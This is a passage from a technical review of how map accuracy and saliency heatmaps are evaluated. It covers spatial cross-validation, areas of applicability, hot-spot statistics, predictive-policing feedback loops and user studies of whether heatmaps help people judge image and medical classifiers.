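Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial cross-validation exaggerates a map's errors. Cross-validation tests a model on each part of the data in turn, after training it on the rest. If a part is a whole region, the model may have to make predictions for conditions that its training data don't contain, although the finished map may include few such places. Ploton and colleagues had partly guarded against this in their single-pixel test by discarding pixels whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

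To measure the bias, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, which let them calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They repeatedly drew 500 cells as training data. Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells were spread evenly or at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error under all three sampling designs.

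Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing maps on a new probability sample, in which every location has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate of the map's accuracy is then unbiased, even if some test points are near training points. However, researchers can rarely sample random locations in a global survey of soil or worms.

The African and Amazonian results are compatible. The African inventories form dense clusters with large gaps between them, so an R² of 0.53 may be accurate for a pixel beside a plot but far too high for one in a gap. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) therefore recommend matching the test to the map. Their preferred method chooses test groups so that the distances from test points to training data resemble the distances from the map's locations to the data.

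When the Amazon experiment was repeated with four sampling designs, this method gave reliable estimates in three. In the fourth, the model had to predict a region with no samples, and even the matched and spatial tests overestimated its accuracy. No split of the data can show how well a model will perform under conditions the data doesn't include.

### Marking places unlike the training data

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose greying out the parts of a map where the test score doesn't apply. What remains is the area of applicability. To find it:

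1. Standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model. If temperature has a weight of 2 and rainfall a weight of 1, a difference of one standard deviation in temperature counts twice as much.
3. For each place k on the map, find the distance dₖ to the most similar training point. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, but measured between predictor values instead of on the ground.
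4. Divide by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training points, to get the dissimilarity index, DIₖ = dₖ/d̄.
5. Calculate the index for every training point too, using the most similar point outside its own cross-validation group. The 95th percentile of these values is the threshold.
6. Grey out every place whose index is above the threshold.

In the illustration, dₖ is 2.46 and d̄ is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. In a separate case study with artificial data for Europe, the threshold was 0.59. The model's cross-validation error was 0.08, and its true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it.

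A more common uncertainty map shows how much predictions vary among the trees in a random forest. In the case study, its pattern did not match the true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them. Beyond the range of the training data, the trees can all give similar wrong predictions because each repeats the value it learned at the edge of that range.

The method also helps explain why random and spatial cross-validation disagree. With clustered training points, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and a small area of applicability, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a much larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was about right for its own area, so a mapmaker who publishes the whole map with the random cross-validation error overstates the map's accuracy.

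Meyer and Pebesma generated their artificial data directly from the predictors, but a real place can match the training data on every measured variable and still differ in some unmeasured way. Its index will then be low, even though the prediction may be badly wrong. A high index means that the error is unknown, but not necessarily large.

The border of the grey area also depends on the choice of threshold. *waywiser* (2023) describes a different one, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A single odd training point can make a poorly covered environment look familiar, so the software in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts nearby training points.

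### Artefacts in recent large maps

Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* that maps have become easy to produce from satellite images and that many are published without adequate validation. One error they describe is dividing training and test data by the tiles in which Sentinel-2 satellite images are supplied. The tiles overlap, so the same ground can be in both sets. Another is training on images from one provider and making the map with images from another that processes them differently, so the model receives inputs unlike those it was tested on.

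Errors also tend to be larger where samples are sparse. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) found that a few samples accounted for much of the total error. These samples averaged 8 others within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest, and the model did particularly badly in the Siberian Arctic.

Some mapmakers now publish a second map showing where to trust the first. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) includes a layer rating confidence in each 500-metre cell, based partly on the model's own uncertainty and on agreement with other global data. *OT on the Map* (2026) maps how well a model trained in one country should work in others. These maps are useful warnings, but they are also predictions, and they are hardest to check where people most need them.

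Errors can also pass from one map to the next. *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2022) points out that several global maps used a global soil map as an input, and that this soil map had itself used modelled climate maps. The later models treated all these predictions as measurements.

### How records create false hot spots

A map can show a hot spot because people looked there more often. Suppose birdwatchers see a species on 10% of visits to any site. A hundred visits to a city park produce ten sightings, and ten visits to a remote wood produce one. A model trained on sightings alone will show the park as ten times as hot as the wood.

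Smoothing can move a hot spot to a place where nothing happened. If five neighbouring blocks have 0, 9, 0, 9 and 0 burglaries, averaging each of the middle three with its two neighbours gives 3, 6 and 3. The middle block, which had no burglaries, is now the hottest. A narrower smoothing width would show two separate peaks, and a much wider one would give every block on the street the same value.

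The borders of the areal units also matter. Suppose six blocks in a row have 1, 1, 8, 8, 1 and 1 burglaries. Grouped in pairs from the left, they give totals of 2, 16 and 2, with a hot spot in the middle. If the borders move by one block, the two middle pairs each have 9 burglaries and the single peak disappears.

In policing, a predicted map can influence the crime records later used to train the model. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a predictive-policing algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm targeted areas that already had many recorded drug crimes, although estimates from a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When they added recorded crimes in the targeted areas to simulate heavier policing, the predictions concentrated there even more.

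Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with a simple model. Each day, police visit district A with probability a, which is A's share of all recorded crimes, and otherwise visit district B. They add a record only if they find a crime, which happens on a fraction λ_A or λ_B of visits. The expected numbers of new records per day are

A: a × λ_A and B: (1 − a) × λ_B

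If λ_A and λ_B are equal but A starts with 60 of the 100 records, A will also get 60% of the new records on average. The new data then seem to confirm a difference that doesn't exist. If λ_A is even slightly higher than λ_B, A's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%.

The proposed remedy is to keep each new record with a probability equal to the other district's share. If a is district A's share and λ_A and λ_B are the real crime rates, the expected additions become a(1 − a)λ_A for district A and (1 − a)aλ_B for district B, so the records grow in proportion to the real rates. Crimes reported by the public weaken the feedback but don't remove it.

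A test on later police records can miss this problem. If police use the map to plan patrols and record crimes mainly where they patrol, the map will score well because it influenced where the data were collected.

### What a statistical hot spot means

Analysts often use the Getis-Ord statistic to decide which areas count as hot spots. For area i, it compares the total in i and its neighbours with the total expected if the same values were scattered over the map at random:

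Gᵢ* = (Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − x̄ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ) / (s × √[(n Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² − (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)²) / (n − 1)])

Here xⱼ is the value in area j, wᵢⱼ is 1 if j is i itself or a neighbour and 0 otherwise, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all n values. Without clustering, Gᵢ* roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Areas with Gᵢ* above 1.96 are hot spots at the usual 5% level, and those with Gᵢ* below −1.96 are cold spots.

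Suppose a city has 100 cells with an average of 4 burglaries per cell and a standard deviation of 3. One cell and its eight neighbours have 63 burglaries in total, which is 27 more than the expected 9 × 4 = 36. Gᵢ* divides this difference by 3 × √(819/99), or about 8.63, to give 3.13. The statistic finds clusters of high values but can miss a single extreme one. For example, a cell with 20 burglaries whose eight neighbours have 2 each gets a value of 0, because the total is exactly 36.

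A cold spot is a cluster of low values. It may be a safe district, or one where few people live or few officers patrol.

As with other heatmaps, an analyst who tests every cell needs to correct for the number of tests. Here, side-by-side cells also share most of their data (six of the nine cells), so false hot spots tend to form convincing patches. The Bonferroni correction for 100 cells raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.48, so the cell with 3.13 no longer passes. Controlling the expected share of false hot spots among those reported is less strict.

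Neither correction helps if the values are a model's predictions instead of observations. A model that smooths over space gives neighbouring cells similar values, so the test will find clusters whether or not the real values are clustered.

### Species maps made from paintings

A good test score doesn't show that a map's predictors have anything to do with its subject. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, modelled where 509 European species live. They built some models from real climate and terrain data and others from values taken from paintings. Most of the painting models counted as good by the usual measures, and some scored higher than models built from real environmental variables.

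The likely reason is that a painting laid over a map is also spatially autocorrelated, meaning that nearby places get similar colours. Several paintings together give each region a distinctive combination of colours, which can identify the region as the climate variables can in central Africa. The scores distinguished real predictors from paintings better when the test data were far from the training data, but Fourcade and colleagues still advise great caution in interpreting them. They recommend choosing predictors based on what is known about the species.

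### Explaining a geographic model

An attribution map can be perfectly faithful to a species distribution model and still highlight something irrelevant to the species, such as a patch of blue paint when the predictors are paintings. When the predictors are environmental data, a map that highlights rainfall may be just as misleading, because rainfall can stand in for location or for anything else that varies from place to place. Rainfall may also be a suppressor, which only cancels noise in another predictor. High importance is therefore weak evidence that rainfall matters to the species, especially if coordinates alone predict equally well.

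Some researchers have instead tried to measure the importance of location itself. Chen and Luo (2025), in *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution*, trained models that received only latitude and longitude, and added up the two Shapley values at each place. They compared the size of the result with local Moran's I, a standard measure of clustering:

Iᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(zⱼ − z̄) / S²

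where zᵢ is the value at place i, z̄ is the mean and S² is the variance. Iᵢ is high if a place and its neighbours are all well above average or all well below it. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.95 or higher for several artificial patterns, and between 0.64 and 0.88 for housing data from California.

Much of this agreement follows from the formulas. By completeness, the two Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the model is accurate, the size of their sum is about |zᵢ − z̄|. On a smooth map, the neighbours' values are close to zᵢ, so Moran's I is roughly proportional to (zᵢ − z̄)². The comparison is then roughly between |zᵢ − z̄| and its square. For values that change steadily from one side of a map to the other, the correlation between these is √(15/16), or 0.968, and Chen and Luo report 0.9679 for their horizontal pattern.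 Both maps mark places far from average, but neither shows why houses there are expensive.

The effect of location is harder to separate out when a model has other inputs. *SX-GeoTree* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Shapley values that treats all the coordinates as one player. The paper's own method trains a model to give similar explanations for places where the predictors relate to the outcome in similar ways. This made the explanations more consistent and reduced accuracy only slightly. But because the training rewards consistency, a smooth explanation map from such a model is not independent evidence of a smooth pattern in the world.

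*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) separates the effect of location from the effect of the other predictors. In one set of runs, the coordinates stay fixed while predictors such as recent crime are replaced with their median values. In the other, selected areas are given the coordinates of other areas and everything else stays fixed. Mohammadi and Aslansefat then fit a simple linear model to each set of results. An area's geographic sensitivity is the estimated change in the average prediction when the area keeps its real position instead of being moved.

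They applied this to a model that predicts next month's crime in 168 small areas of Hull, England. Of the 20 most sensitive areas, 16 were in places that a crime expert had marked as informative, compared with about 7 expected by chance. The p-value was about 0.00001, but the test assumes that neighbouring areas are independent, which exaggerates the evidence. Across all 168 areas, ranking by sensitivity separated marked from unmarked areas with an AUC of only 0.60. Agreement with an expert also shows only that the ranking is plausible.

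Coordinates contributed almost nothing to the Hull model's accuracy. R² was 0.8952 with them and 0.8957 without them, probably because each area's crime history already identifies high-crime places. A map of geographic sensitivity can therefore show clear hot areas even when the model predicts just as well without coordinates. Changing an area's coordinates also creates combinations that may not exist, such as a city-centre district's housing and crime history at a suburb's location.

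How places are grouped also affects these maps. In a study of Seattle house prices, Mohammadi and Aslansefat divided 16,581 sales into 100 groups and coloured each sale by its group's value. The map therefore contains only 100 estimates, although it looks more detailed. A group with more sales can also get a larger value simply because it has more influence on the average prediction.

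## Do people judge models better when they see heatmaps?

Even a heatmap that describes a model correctly is useful only if it helps people do something, such as predict what the model will do with new inputs, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions. These goals are separate. Someone who knows that a model calls every animal on snow a wolf can predict its answers very well, but still has to recognise a wolf to tell when the model is wrong. A doctor who spots a model's mistake may still not know the right diagnosis.

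### Predicting a model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn to predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One group never saw heatmaps, and another saw a control map that marks conspicuous parts of a picture without using the model.

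People predicted a model's answers in three tasks. In the first, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to distinguish. The third used an ImageNet network that often misclassified kit foxes and red foxes. In both animal tasks, the model got about half of the pictures wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help people predict its answers. The table shows how often people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tasks.

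| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

For huskies and wolves, people did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no heatmap. For leaves, they did significantly better with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. No method helped with the foxes. The husky and leaf results are good evidence that heatmaps can help, because people had to apply what they had learned to new pictures without seeing a map. The husky model was a favourable case, though, since snow and grass are easy to recognise once a map highlights them.

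Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control group scored lower than the group without heatmaps on huskies and wolves. The evidence for this is weak, since the gap is only three points and the control group did slightly better on the leaves.

### Noticing a wrong answer

People often can't tell from a heatmap whether a model's answer is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one, participants saw photographs of birds with Grad-CAM maps and judged whether the model had identified the species correctly. The researchers hid the species names, so participants had little besides the maps to judge by. Participants accepted 72.4% of the model's correct answers, but also 67.2% of its wrong ones.

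Given these figures, a convincing heatmap should only slightly increase anyone's confidence in the model's answer. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, so the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. A heatmap that convinces a typical participant multiplies those odds by 0.724/0.672, or about 1.08, which raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 81%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But they had no group that judged the answers without heatmaps, so they can't show that the maps caused the misplaced trust, which may have come from some people's tendency to say yes.

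A second task removed that problem. Participants saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. When asked to identify the species the model had chosen, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. The maps probably drew people towards the model's answer, which helps only if that answer is correct.

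*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* gives unreliable results because it asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This objection mainly concerns methods that explain a picture by comparing its parts with training examples. It applies less to the four-way choice, where people just pick an answer.

Software could use heatmaps more consistently than people do, but Chapagai and colleagues found little benefit from this in chest X-rays. They measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest. At the two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half of the alarms with the largest margin above the alarm threshold reduced this to 42.1%, but keeping the half with the most concentrated heat reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, where the network was trained, selecting by heat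 slightly increased the share of false alarms, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

They also built an error detector from the network's confidence and added the heat measure to it. At the NIH, alarms with more concentrated heat were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, the relationship was reversed, and adding the heat measure made the detector worse. The results rule out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 at any of the hospitals, at least for this measure of plausibility.

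### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

A developer who already suspects a shortcut knows which pictures to inspect and where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the developer has no such suspicion. They trained networks on images with a planted shortcut, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and put a tag on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

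A network was confirmed to rely on the shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time. It counted as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The heatmaps were informative when the researchers knew about the tag. In the bone-age task, their structural similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the maps of sound networks, which didn't use the tag, also had similarities from 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

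A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so a developer who inspects only untagged pictures has to detect the shortcut from subtler signs. For three of the four methods, maps of untagged pictures from sound networks and shortcut networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues call weak. The shortcut had therefore changed the maps, but a developer with only one network has no second set of maps to compare.

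The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. TCAV, one of the explanations tested, measures how much a concept the user names, such as stripes, affects the model's prediction of a class. The table gives some of the median answers.

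| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the shortcut model, and with a warning only TCAV did. The heatmaps helped somewhat, lowering the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical user was undecided about a model they should have rejected.

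*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically than the earlier study, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare explanations from models with and without the shortcut. A difference that software can measure between two models is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that a person looking at one model would notice anything. Such discoveries are possible, since heatmaps revealed the unnoticed tag in the horse photographs. However, *Mask of Truth* notes that methods for detecting shortcuts in medical images often look for a single type and rely on prior knowledge of it.

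### Making better decisions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

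In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model, shown with explanations, raised this by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that explanations did not offset this harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of predictions and explanations, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations added.

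The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Many clinicians may not have understood what this meant, since nearly 67% were unaware that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. The researchers suggest that training or written explanations might work better. The trial used written cases, whereas clinicians with real patients can examine them again or order more tests.

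Other medical results are slightly more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and it could also have come from looking at the scans again, since the maps were shown after the predictions. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

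*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a small study in which experts who saw heatmaps in addition to other explanations were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those who didn't. If heatmaps made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. In a separate study of lay people, participants' accuracy depended most on whether the model was accurate, and they seemed to trust it too much.

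### Agreement with radiologists

Many studies compare heatmaps with experts' markings to avoid the expense of testing users. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree.

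Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the second group's. Its hottest point also fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material).

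Chapagai and colleagues later found a similar gap on X-rays from the same collection. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, while radiologists reached 88.8%.

Like any comparison with expert outlines, these scores measure plausibility. They would measure faithfulness only if we knew that the network relied on the whole finding and nothing else. In the study by Saporta and colleagues, the network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well (AUC 0.969), but the heatmap's hottest point was on the device only 35.7% of the time. The heatmap may have been wrong, or the network may have detected the devices from something nearby. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the heatmap method causes poor localisation.

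Researchers still use these outlines as a benchmark, for example to score the maps of *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray model. But better localisation may not make a map more useful. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap covered the object and how confident people were in the model's answer. They also found no meaningful relationship between coverage and which of four maps people chose.

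### Do mathematical scores predict usefulness?

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared user ratings, user performance and mathematical measures in one experiment. They divided 166 graduates, recruited for their background in information technology, into groups that saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one class with their heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six other pictures it would classify correctly.

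The three groups reported similar trust and satisfaction, but the group using Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy best. Its estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Yet guided backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven mathematical measures, including the deletion test. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the maps helped.

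The links between individual measures and performance were inconsistent. Better deletion scores were associated with more accurate estimates in the guided backpropagation and LIME groups, but better insertion scores were associated with less accurate estimates in the LIME group. The analysis covered only 12 classes and allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few classes that were unusually easy to judge could have produced these links.

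Colin and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between a method's deletion score and how much it helped people, and some of the top-scoring methods were among the least useful. Faithfulness may still matter to users, because deletion scores may be poor measures of it. They depend heavily on the replacement value, and a map can score well for the wrong reasons.

### Why a faithful map can fail and an unfaithful one can convince

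A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the network may have responded to their length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues think this is why heatmaps didn't help with the foxes. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. They compared only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain this result.

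A map can also faithfully show the evidence for "kit fox" when the user wants to know why the network chose kit fox over red fox. Elisha and colleagues point out that current benchmarks can't detect this mismatch. Even when a map contains the answer, the user has to recognise it, which the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial mostly failed to do with bone density.

An unfaithful map can raise people's confidence in a model because they judge the map by their own idea of what the model should use. For example, a program could always colour the bird in a photograph red without consulting the model. The map would look sensible whether or not the model identified the species correctly, so it would seem to confirm every answer.

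When people rate how much they trust a model, their ratings can favor a misleading heatmap. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate whether they trusted a model's classification based on a heatmap, and whether the heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision. Students could give a high rating on either question because the heatmap showed them how the model works, or only because it matched what they expected. To tell these apart, researchers need to include wrong classifications and models that rely on shortcuts, and check whether trust falls in those cases.
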